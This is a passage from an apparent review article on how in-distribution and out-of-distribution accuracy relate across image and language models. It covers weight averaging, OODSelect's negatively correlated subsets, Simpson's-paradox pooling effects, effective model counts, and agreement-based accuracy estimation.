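The weight-averaged model is better than both of the originals on all six tests. It scores 86.8% on ImageNet and averages 76.9% on the five shifted sets, whereas mixing the two models' answers at random would give 81.4% and 71.0%.

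The averaged model also keeps some effective robustness at high accuracy, which Andreassen and colleagues had not managed. On the logit line they fitted for ImageNetV2, zero-shot CLIP has an effective robustness of 5.8 points, fine-tuned CLIP about zero and the averaged model 1.8. (The 2019 formula, in plain percentages, gives 3.4 for the averaged model.) A model can therefore have high ImageNet accuracy and still lie above the line, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't end at such a model.

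Averaging works only if accuracy stays high along the straight path between the two sets of weights. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives one that does no better than guessing. CLIP's fine-tuned weights start from the zero-shot ones, which seems to help, but a common starting point isn't always enough. The 100 BERT models all started from the same pretrained BERT. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that the models that did well on HANS's word-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

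Wortsman and colleagues also found that the learning rate can affect accuracy under shift much more than ImageNet accuracy. With ten epochs of fine-tuning, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed a smaller CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points but its accuracy under shift by as much as 8. Over a wider range of learning rates, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5 points while accuracy under shift fell by 8. This inverse correlation appeared on ordinary test sets and in training without a diversity loss.

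This seems to contradict Andreassen and colleagues, who found that the learning rate made little difference. But they tested a network pretrained on ImageNet, and they used CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of the in-distribution test set. Wortsman and colleagues tested CLIP, which has more robustness to lose, on harsher shifts.

Careless fine-tuning can do much more damage. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), a vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images started with 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 55.4% on sketches. After fine-tuning on the small ImageNetV2 set, its accuracy fell to 59.0% and 12.2%. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy are also expected to do worse on sketches, so not all of the 43-point drop is a departure from the line.

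### Attempts to leave the line on purpose

Researchers have tried many training methods to improve robustness directly, but Taori and colleagues found none that gave consistent gains across natural shifts. Methods that help with artificial corruptions mostly don't help with natural shifts.

Data augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered copies of its pictures, makes training runs more alike. Jordan compared CIFAR-10 networks trained without augmentation to networks trained with it on only a fifth of the data. Both groups averaged about 87.5% ID accuracy, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation. A plot of models trained with heavy augmentation may therefore show less scatter than a plot of models trained without it, although this experiment measured only ID accuracy. Stronger augmentation didn't remove CLIP's sensitivity to fine-tuning settings,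 though. Wortsman and colleagues saw similar trends when they repeated their experiments with it.

Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, gain more when their members have learned from different data. Wortsman and colleagues cite a study by Mustafa and colleagues in which an ensemble of about 15 models pretrained on different datasets beat an ensemble of 15 trained on the same one by 0.8 to 1.6 points under shift. Their own method gained 2 to 15 points by combining two models, one zero-shot and one fine-tuned. The zero-shot model is more confident on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ones, so the combined prediction tends to follow whichever model is stronger on that kind of picture. The team showed this most directly for fine-tuning that changed only the last layer, because averaging the models' weights is then the same as averaging their outputs.

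Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning in several other ways:

- They mixed ImageNet pictures into the CIFAR-10 training data, in case the network was simply forgetting what it had learned. Its ImageNet accuracy ended at 63% instead of 39%, but it kept no more effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1.
- They kept the original ImageNet classifier and mapped its classes to CIFAR-10's, with and without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. Neither version helped.
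- They trained on only the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures, which raised effective robustness but lowered ID accuracy. Phasing out the easy pictures gradually kept ID accuracy high but gained no effective robustness.

The first result shows that a network can remain good at its old task and still lose its advantage on the new one. This counts against the simple explanation that fine-tuned models fall back to the line because they forget the old task.

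### Which shifts reveal the recipe

Recipe choices matter least on test sets that closely imitate the ID data. Weight averaging raised CLIP's accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 2.7 points on ImageNetV2, but by 7 to 15 points on the other four sets in the table. In further tests by Wortsman and colleagues, the gain was about 2 points on the two rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, 3.5 on satellite images taken later, 6.2 on images from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames. ID accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points.

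On natural image shifts, a new seed changes a fully trained classifier's accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. Switching optimizers seems to change it by up to about 6 points, though the loose matching makes that figure uncertain, and changing the fine-tuning method for a large pretrained model can change it by 8 points or more. A seed can have a larger effect on tests that isolate one weakness, changing accuracy by several points on pixelated images and by tens of points on swapped sentences. A plot that used only ImageNetV2 would miss most of these differences.

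## What happens when the models stay fixed and the test data change

Changing the training recipe shows how much models' accuracies can change on a fixed pair of datasets. The opposite experiment keeps the recipes fixed and changes the pair. If similarity between models were enough to produce a line, the same recipes should produce one on any pair.

### Four patterns from the same recipes

Wenzel et al. (*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, 2022) ran this experiment with nine networks pretrained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 copies on 36 datasets and tested them on other datasets with the same labels, which gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD data. They trained every architecture with the same combinations of two learning rates, two training lengths and three kinds of data augmentation. The plots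 leave out networks fine-tuned on only a few images or only in the last layer, so each plot shows at most 9 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 networks.

On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, as in earlier studies. Other pairs gave a vertical streak, with similar ID accuracies but very different OOD accuracies, or a flat line, with poor OOD accuracy for every network. On the rest, the points formed a cloud and the two accuracies were hardly related. The pattern depended mainly on the task:

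| Task | Pairs | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SVIRO (simulated pictures of car interiors) | 90 | Vertical streak |
| DomainNet (objects in photos, drawings and other styles) | 30 | Rising line |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 12 | Rising line |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons and sketches) | 12 | Rising line or vertical streak |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 12 | Rising line or vertical streak |
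| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 12 | Flat line or cloud |
| Camelyon17 (tumour detection) | 1 | Vertical streak |
| Satellite images, iWildCam and cell microscopy | 3 | Rising line |

Some of the rising trends were curved, so the team measured them with rank correlations. The average rank correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, with each task weighted equally, was only 0.49, although the original networks' accuracies on ImageNet and its shifted versions were almost perfectly correlated. Similar models therefore don't guarantee a line, so the datasets must matter.

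When the ID dataset changes, the networks have to be retrained, so only the recipes stay fixed. But within most tasks, the team also tested the same fine-tuned networks on several OOD datasets. A network's accuracy on one of these datasets was better predicted by its average accuracy on the others than by its ID accuracy.

The vertical streaks are weaker evidence against a line than they look, because a steep line is hard to tell from a streak when the models' ID accuracies are close together. On SVIRO, the average ID error ranged from 1.4% for DeiT, a vision transformer, to 4.7% for DenseNet-169. Wenzel and colleagues considered whether the streaks were steep lines and rejected the idea, because the same networks should then do best OOD on every pair, but the order seemed largely random.

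The paper's own averages suggest that ID accuracy may be informative on SVIRO too, but the ID tests are too easy to show it on a single pair. Over the SVIRO pairs, OOD error averaged 21.9% for DeiT and 27.4% for DenseNet-169, and most of the other architectures fell between them in roughly the same order as on the ID tests. DenseNet-169 also had the highest OOD error on PACS, DomainNet and OfficeHome.

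The team also tested whether harder shifts weaken the correlation. They measured difficulty as the share of ID accuracy that models lose on the OOD data, and found no clear relationship. This is some evidence against Teney and colleagues' idea that the patterns appear in sequence as the shift becomes more severe, although accuracy loss is only one measure of severity.

### Why no plot sloped downwards

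Wenzel and colleagues found no pair among the 172 in which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. They concluded that improving ID accuracy is still a good strategy, and suggested that trade-offs may exist but are probably uncommon in test sets that were not chosen adversarially.

This evidence is weaker than the count of 172 pairs suggests. More than half of the pairs come from SVIRO, where the range of ID accuracies is so narrow that a falling trend would be as hard to detect as a rising one. A consistent result across pairs doesn't rule out a trade-off either, since Teney and colleagues showed on Camelyon17 that pooling results across networks can hide one.

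The choice of recipes may also have concealed trade-offs between ID and OOD accuracy. The team first tried four learning rates and four training lengths on three of the datasets, then kept two of each, chosen to include every architecture's best-performing combination. This removed the two highest learning rates and the shortest and longest training lengths (3 and 1,000 epochs). With only two training lengths left, the plots can't show how ID and OOD accuracy change during training, where Teney and colleagues found their trade-offs.

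Some of the remaining combinations failed to train properly. A network that has learned very little does badly on both datasets, and a few such networks are enough to tilt the trend in a plot upwards, so Wenzel and colleagues advised readers to focus on the denser parts of the plots.

The absence of falling trends is therefore evidence about well-tuned, pretrained networks, not just the datasets. It doesn't show that a wider choice of recipes would have revealed such trends.

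### Pictures on which better models do worse

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, studied test data one picture at a time rather than as whole datasets. They trained many copies of a network, tested them repeatedly during training, and, for each picture, plotted the chance of a right answer against overall test accuracy. They called this curve the picture's accuracy profile.

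Many profiles rise, but some fall over part of the range. In one photo labelled "Dalmatian", for example, only the more accurate networks notice a soccer ball, and it draws them away from the correct label. To measure such falls, the team used a non-monotonicity score:

score = ∫ max(0, −A′(p)) dp.

Here A(p) is the chance of a right answer at overall accuracy p, and A′(p) is the slope of the profile. The score is the sum of all the falls in the profile, without subtracting the rises. A profile that rises to 0.8, falls to 0.3 and rises again to 0.9 scores 0.5.

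The team counted a picture as non-monotone if it scored above 0.1, and found that a significant fraction of pictures in standard test sets did. Chance probably accounts for some of them, because the ImageNet profiles used only ten copies of each network, so one copy changing from right to wrong lowers a profile by 0.1.

Falling profiles contradict the simplest explanations of the line. Recht and colleagues' skill-and-difficulty calculation and Mania and Sra's perfect ordering imply that a better model does at least as well on every picture. Accuracy averaged over a test set can follow a line even when better models do worse on many individual pictures.

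Kaplun and colleagues then collected the pictures with the most strongly falling profiles from CINIC-10, a dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found an almost perfect line. They first kept only pictures that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly, because wrong labels also create falling profiles. The better a network recognises cats, the more often it is marked wrong on a cat labelled as a dog. From the remaining pictures, they took the 100 in each class with the highest scores for ResNet-18 networks.

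On these 1,000 pictures, which the team named CIFAR-10-Neg, accuracy fell by about 20 points as accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%. The same happened with DenseNet-121, which the team had not used to choose the pictures. However, all of these networks are weak for CIFAR-10, where good ones exceed 95%.

### How falling parts can add up to a rising line

The arithmetic that connects single pictures to a whole test set is simple. Fit a straight line for each picture, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and right (1) or wrong (0) on the vertical. In plain percentages, the slope for the whole test set is then exactly the average of the slopes for its pictures. An invented test set of 100 pictures illustrates this:

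| Pictures | Number | Slope of each |
|---|---|---|
| Better models do worse | 20 | −1 |
| All models do equally well | 50 | 0 |
| Better models do better | 30 | +3 |

The whole set has a slope of (−20 + 0 + 90)/100 = +0.7, so its plot rises. The first two groups, which make up 70% of the test set, have a combined slope of −20/70, or about −0.29, so their plot would fall even though better models do worse on only 20% of the pictures. The correlation on that 70% could even be −1, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is.

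### Searching standard test sets for falling trends

Salaudeen and colleagues built their aggregation study around a search for subsets of this kind. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table that records which models got which OOD examples right. It gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

correlation(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy on the selected examples) + λ × (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

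Both accuracies are in probits. The first term pushes the correlation towards −1, and the second keeps the number of selected examples close to a chosen size S. The team repeated the search for many values of S. The search may miss the best subset of a given size, so there could be larger subsets with a negative correlation than the ones it found.

The study used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections to detect whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the OOD test set was a fifth collection, from a single institution. The table gives the largest subset the team found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

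| OOD test set | Correlation, all examples | Largest falling subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, second hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
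| Camelyon17, first hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The team found a falling subset that covers more than half of the test set only in the chest X-rays. CivilComments might have one too, but the team tested no subset sizes between 25,000 and 50,000 comments.

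In two rows, the rank correlation is positive, which suggests that a few unusual models produce the negative correlation. The team wrote that rank correlations left their conclusions unchanged. This is true for the chest X-rays but not for the PACS subset or the largest subset from the second hospital. In a smaller subset of 15,000 examples from that hospital, both measures are negative (−0.58 and −0.71).

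In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages match the subset sizes, but the correlations support a weaker claim. At a correlation of −0.3, ID accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation in OOD accuracy, so the best ID model may be far from the worst on the subset. A subset can also contain many examples on which all the models do equally well, as in the invented test set.

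In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues described the positive correlation as "often" an artefact of aggregation, but in the published abstract they wrote that it "can be" one. The later wording fits the evidence better, because large random subsets of these test sets still show a positive correlation.

### Chance, difficulty and wrong labels

A search through tens of thousands of examples could easily find a subset that shows an inverse correlation only by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by using 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose between versions of the search, and the last 20% to measure the correlations. A quirk of the models used for selection would be unlikely to recur in models that had no part in it.

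They also compared the selected subsets with subsets chosen in three simpler ways. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, as expected. The examples least similar to the ID data, as measured with CLIP, often gave a positive correlation too. The most frequently misclassified examples mostly gave correlations near zero or positive, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative trends in the selected subsets.

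The comparison with difficult examples is more convincing on some test sets than on others. Many of the smallest sets of difficult examples have a correlation of exactly zero, probably because every model got every example wrong. At the second Camelyon17 hospital, the 2,500 most misclassified examples had a correlation of −0.48 and a rank correlation of −0.74. The 7,500 most misclassified chest X-rays had a correlation of −0.44. On these two test sets, selecting difficult examples produces some of the falling trend.

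Wrong labels are harder to rule out. Splitting the models doesn't help, because every competent model tends to be marked wrong on a mislabelled example. In a task with two classes, a model's accuracy on mislabelled examples is 100% minus its accuracy with the correct labels, so it falls exactly as fast as true accuracy rises. Kaplun and colleagues removed suspect pictures beforehand, while Salaudeen and colleagues relied on the comparison with difficult examples. A modest number of wrong labels, combined with many examples on which the models hardly differ, could in principle produce a large falling subset.

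The chest X-rays offer some evidence of a more systematic cause. In the selected subset, 68% of patients fell into one category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set. The share of X-rays with no abnormality hardly changed (39% against 38%), so the search hadn't simply collected one class. Salaudeen and colleagues also reported that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest. Labelling errors could produce this concentration in particular conditions only if they were specific to those conditions rather than random.

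The team had no such patient records for most of the other datasets. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures showed bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded pictures showed bobcats in daylight at the centre of the frame. This is consistent with models relying on daylight as a cue. The team also asked language and vision models to describe what set the selected pictures apart, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

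### Models trained in other ways

The falling trends generalise less well to models that differ more from those used in the search, as the chest X-ray test with separate architecture families showed. The search also pooled pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, so part of a falling trend may come from mixing different groups of models. The next section discusses this possibility.

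The trend disappeared for CLIP-style zero-shot vision-language models. On the selected subsets, their accuracy rose with their ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warned against interpreting this as evidence of robustness. These models hadn't been fitted to the ID data, so both test sets may be OOD for them, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public.

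CIFAR-10-Neg provides a cleaner comparison because all the networks were trained on CIFAR-10. When Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 from scratch, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg's 1,000 pictures fell as CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. Accuracy on the same pictures rose with CIFAR-10 accuracy when the team pretrained these architectures on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuned CLIP models also showed a rising trend, but that is less informative because the team had used CLIP to filter the pictures.

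Pretraining had a similar effect on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, where it removed nearly all the falling profiles. At equal overall accuracy, a pretrained ResNet-18 and one trained from scratch also differed more from each other than a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 that were both trained from scratch. Wenzel and colleagues used only pretrained networks, which may be another reason none of their plots sloped downwards.

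## How the mix of models changes the fitted line and the verdict on robustness

The falling trends that Salaudeen and colleagues report may come partly from mixing pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch. When a plot combines several groups of models, the line fitted to all the points can slope the opposite way from the line fitted to each group.

### Pooling groups with different trends

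Suppose three networks trained from scratch (group A) and three pretrained ones (group B) have these ID and OOD accuracies, in percent:

| Group | First model, ID / OOD | Second model, ID / OOD | Third model, ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 / 50 | 75 / 48 | 80 / 46 |
| B | 82 / 66 | 87 / 64 | 92 / 62 |

Within each group, OOD accuracy falls by 2 points for every 5-point increase in ID accuracy, and the correlation is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is about +0.70. It is positive only because group B averages 12 points more than group A on the ID test and 16 points more on the OOD test. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

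Both correlations are correct. The pooled one is more useful for choosing between a pretrained network and one trained from scratch. But someone limited to group A who picks the model with the best ID accuracy gets the worst OOD accuracy in that group.

Pooling can also turn two rising trends into a falling one. If group A had OOD accuracies of 62, 64 and 66 and group B had 46, 48 and 50, the correlation would be +1 within each group and −0.70 overall. Salaudeen and colleagues' search could have created this pattern by selecting images that pretrained networks tend to misclassify. Plotting pretrained and other networks separately would reveal the problem, but testing the result on held-out models wouldn't if they included both kinds.

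Pooling model families gives a more precise estimate because it includes more models. But König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that the estimate then averages over real differences between the families. They also warn about comparing published models of different ages. Newer models tend to have both newer architectures and newer training data, so a plot can't show which of the two made them better.

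### A reversal on a language-model leaderboard

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a real reversal on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored 4,576 language models on six benchmarks. Two of these are MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, whose questions require several steps of reasoning about a story. The table gives the rank correlation between MATH and MuSR scores.

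| Models | Correlation | Correlation with model size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 188 selected models | −0.635 | −0.625 |
| All 4,576 models | about +0.5 | +0.32 (3,502 models of known size) |

The 188 models were those with publicly available scores on every subtask, and they over-represent well-known models. The 95% confidence interval for the negative correlation runs from −0.714 to −0.540, so the correlation isn't due to chance in a small sample.

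This result shows that the choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation between two fixed tests. It is not a failure of accuracy-on-the-line, because MATH and MuSR test different skills and aren't ID and OOD tests of the same task.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size. Most of the 188 well-known models are large, whereas the full leaderboard mixes small and large models, and large ones tend to do better on both benchmarks. But Sha and Zhao's figures suggest that size explains only a small part of the reversal. If size were the whole explanation, holding it constant would nearly close the gap between the two correlations. Instead, the gap only shrinks from about 1.14 to 0.95. The remaining gap presumably reflects other differences between well-known models and the others, such as training style, which they also mention.

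Some correlations depend less on which models are included. The rank correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro, two other benchmarks on the leaderboard, ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 across all seven subgroups of models that the study checked.

### The spread of accuracies

A wide spread of accuracies raises R² and also makes the slope of the line more certain. In two invented collections of five models each, a model's OOD accuracy is 0.8 times its ID accuracy plus a deviation. Both collections have the same five deviations (+2, −1, −2, −1 and +2 points).

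| Collection | ID accuracies | OOD accuracies | R² | Slope and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 42, 47, 54, 63, 74 | 0.98 | 0.8 ± 0.07 |
| Narrow | 88, 89, 90, 91, 92 | 72.4, 70.2, 70.0, 71.8, 75.6 | 0.31 | 0.8 ± 0.7 |

The line is typically off by 1.7 points in both collections. A researcher who saw only the wide collection would report an almost perfect line, while one who saw only the narrow collection couldn't rule out a slope of zero.

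A high R² therefore doesn't mean that the line can predict which of two good models will do better on the OOD test. If two models are 1 point apart on the ID test, the line predicts a difference of 0.8 points on the OOD test, which is smaller than its typical error. A low R² among the best models also doesn't mean that the trend no longer holds.

One solution is to compare correlations only over the same range. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of models that predict how strongly drug molecules bind to their targets, compares groups of examples using correlations calculated only within a fixed window of binding strengths. For accuracy plots, the equivalent is to compare two collections of models only where their ID accuracies overlap.

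### A thousand models that count as a few

Copying a model adds a point to the plot but no evidence. Models that share code, training data or a parent model are a milder case of the same problem. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly the evidence shrinks. If n models come in groups of m, and two models from the same group have accuracies that correlate at ρ, their average is about as precise as the average of

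n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Teney and colleagues' 1,000 tumour classifiers came from ten networks, with 100 classifiers built on each. If ρ were 0.9, they would count as about 11 independent models, and even at 0.5 they would count as only 20.

The formula applies to an average. Grouping affects a fitted slope less if ID accuracy varies a lot within each group, as it does when researchers plot a network at several points in training. The 1,000 classifiers are therefore better evidence about the trend within those ten networks than about networks in general.

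Shared ancestry isn't always obvious from a list of models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture and traced them to six separately trained base models. Its tests also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. Related models can make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues describe two Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, that gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong.

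But models can also make similar errors without a common parent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. The correlation between two models' patterns of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. By the study's measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Belonging to the same family can't explain most of this overlap, since models from different families were nearly as similar. Some questions are probably hard for all the models.

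The number of independent models in a collection also depends on what the researcher measures. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied companies that test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. They calculated that 27 related versions require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions are.

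They then measured the similarity for five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model. The typical correlation between versions was 0.89 on individual questions but only 0.46 on the average of the two benchmark scores. The average weights the benchmarks equally, although one had 14,042 questions and the other 1,319, so most of its noise comes from the smaller one, on which the versions were less alike. The correlation rose to 0.92 when the team treated whole subjects in the large benchmark, rather than single questions, as the random sample. A count of independent models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score it applies to.

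### One model, several baselines

Effective robustness is measured relative to the fitted line, so all of these problems affect it. Suppose a new model has 85% ID and 60% OOD accuracy, and the baseline is the line fitted to the six models in the first example.

| Baseline models | Predicted OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 44.0% | +16.0 points |
| Group B | 64.8% | −4.8 points |
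| All six | 59.1% | +0.9 points |

The new model looks very robust, slightly fragile or ordinary depending only on which models are used to fit the line. The first figure is the least trustworthy because no model in group A has an ID accuracy above 80%, so the line has to be extrapolated.

Ponnock (2026) reports a real case in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, which compares two ways of using a pretrained vision transformer. One is to fine-tune it, and the other is to train a new network to copy its attention maps, which record how much each part of an image draws on every other part. Ponnock trained three networks each way, with different random seeds, and others from scratch. The table gives the effective robustness of the fine-tuned network minus that of the copying network, in probits and averaged over four shifted test sets.

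| Baseline models | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 finished models | −0.018 | −0.012 | +0.053 |
| Fine-tuned and from scratch | −0.084 | −0.046 | +0.042 |
| Fine-tuned, from scratch and ordinary copying | −0.034 | −0.026 | +0.052 |

For the first seed, the copying network's advantage is more than four times as large with the second baseline as with the first. Near 50% accuracy, the advantage corresponds to about 0.7 percentage points with the first baseline and 3.4 with the second.

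Pooling probably explains this. In the second baseline, the networks trained from scratch have ID accuracies of about 85% and the fine-tuned ones about 89%. The fine-tuned ones also keep a larger share of their accuracy under shift, so the line through the two clusters is steep. The line therefore predicts a very low OOD accuracy when extended down to 82.5%, the ID accuracy of the first copying network, which makes that network look robust.

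The same network was more robust under all three baselines, but not under a different definition of robustness. Ponnock's main measure, OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, favoured the fine-tuned network for all three seeds. Ponnock added the fitted lines later as a check, and warned that 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% are not enough to determine the line well.

### Estimating OOD accuracy from agreement

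Some methods use a collection of models in place of labels. Two models "agree" on a picture if they give it the same label, and researchers can count agreements without knowing the right answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when neural networks' accuracies lie close to a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks usually lie close to nearly the same line. This gives a way to estimate OOD accuracy from unlabelled pictures:

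1. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the ID pictures and on the unlabelled OOD pictures.
2. Fit a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale.
3. Use that line to predict each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

A refined version also uses how often each particular pair agrees. If a is the slope of the agreement line, then for any two models

average probit(OOD accuracy) = probit(OOD agreement) + a × (average probit(ID accuracy) − probit(ID agreement)).

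Each pair gives one equation, and with three or more models, a least-squares fit gives an estimate for each model. The last column of the table shows the average error of this version.

| OOD test set | Accuracy line: slope, intercept | Agreement line: slope, intercept | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 |
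| Later satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 |
| Unfamiliar wildlife cameras | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 |

The two lines can differ even when both fit well. For a model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line predicts 80.2% on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line predicts 75.7%.

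The fit for wildlife photos may be poor partly because Baek and colleagues pooled pretrained models with others. They combined 157 models, 81 of them pretrained, and wrote that both kinds followed the same trend, but Miller and colleagues had found a separate line for each kind on this dataset.

The method depends on the kind of models in the collection. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, classical methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement rates followed different lines. Mixing network architectures had no consistent effect. Twenty networks with different architectures gave better estimates than twenty that shared one on CIFAR-10.1 and the foggy images, but on the satellite images, with ten networks in each group, the single-architecture group did better. Checkpoints from one training run also worked, though less well,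 with average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

Fine-tuned copies of one large pretrained model are riskier, because they may make nearly the same mistakes. If two copies agree on 95% of ID pictures and 94% of OOD pictures, the method predicts little loss of accuracy because agreement has hardly dropped. It would predict this even if both copies' accuracy fell from 90% to 70% because they made the same new mistakes.

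In 2024 Saxena, Kim and colleagues tested ways of avoiding this in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*. They trained many classifiers on the features of a single CLIP model and fine-tuned language models many times. Within each collection, they varied either the last layer's random starting weights, the order of the training examples, or which 10% of the examples they used. They always varied the length of training too, to get a wide enough range of ID accuracies. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score.

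| What varied | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| Order of the examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| Choice of examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 15.5 |

For a model with 50% accuracy, a relative error of 37% is 18.5 percentage points. When the models differed in the order or choice of examples, they agreed almost as often on OOD data as on ID data. Different starting weights made their mistakes more varied. The team had no theory of why varying the starting weights worked so much better, and the method was unreliable for zero-shot models.

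It did work for a collection of language models fine-tuned from several base models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. These models also fell on a single accuracy line, and Saxena and colleagues suspected this was because the base models had been pretrained on similar text.

Agreement can rank models well even when it gives poor estimates of their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of predicting OOD performance, tested a simpler method that uses the agreement rate as the estimate. On a set of cell microscopy images, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.979 with true performance. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, the same method had an average error of 8.7 points on that dataset. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found a similar problem with two ways of estimating language models' accuracy without labels. Both ranked the models nearly correctly, with a rank correlation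 of 0.97, but overestimated every model's accuracy, by averages of 10 and 14 points.

### Reporting practices

A study should state its rule for including models, preferably chosen before anyone looks at the OOD scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied an inclusion rule to language-model benchmarks. It kept only benchmarks with scores for at least sixty models, which excluded one with 26, and reported the number of models used to compute each correlation. A rule for models could specify the training data, whether the models were pretrained, and how many checkpoints to include from each run.

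A plot should also mark groups of related models and show a fit for each. When reporting one number per group is impractical, two correlations can summarise them all, one between the group averages and one after subtracting each group's average from its members. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) used these two correlations to check whether certain scores predict how useful artificial training images will be. For one score, the correlation was 0.677 between families of benchmarks but only 0.235 within them.

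The trend within a group can be very uncertain when the group is small. Linguists face this problem too. Related languages inherit features from a common ancestor, so *Computational Typology* (2025) estimated the correlation between two grammatical features separately across language families and within them. The correlation across families was clearly positive. Within families, the estimate was 0.504, but the plausible range ran from −0.671 to 0.983. Some families of image classifiers may likewise have too few models to determine the trend within them.

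Residuals, the distances of the models from the line, show problems that R² doesn't. In the six-model example, the residuals from the pooled line are +2.6, −3.3 and −9.2 points in group A and +9.2, +3.3 and −2.6 in group B. They fall steadily within both groups, which is a clear sign that one line doesn't describe the data. Residuals in percentage points also show how wrong a prediction is likely to be, whatever the spread of accuracies.

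A harder test is to leave out a whole family, fit the line to the rest and predict the missing models. A line fitted to all six models misses them by 5 points on average. If each model is predicted from a line fitted to the other five, the average error rises to 7 points. If each family is predicted from a line fitted to the other, every prediction is off by 20.8 points. Leaving out single models hardly reveals the problem, because each model's relatives remain in the fit.

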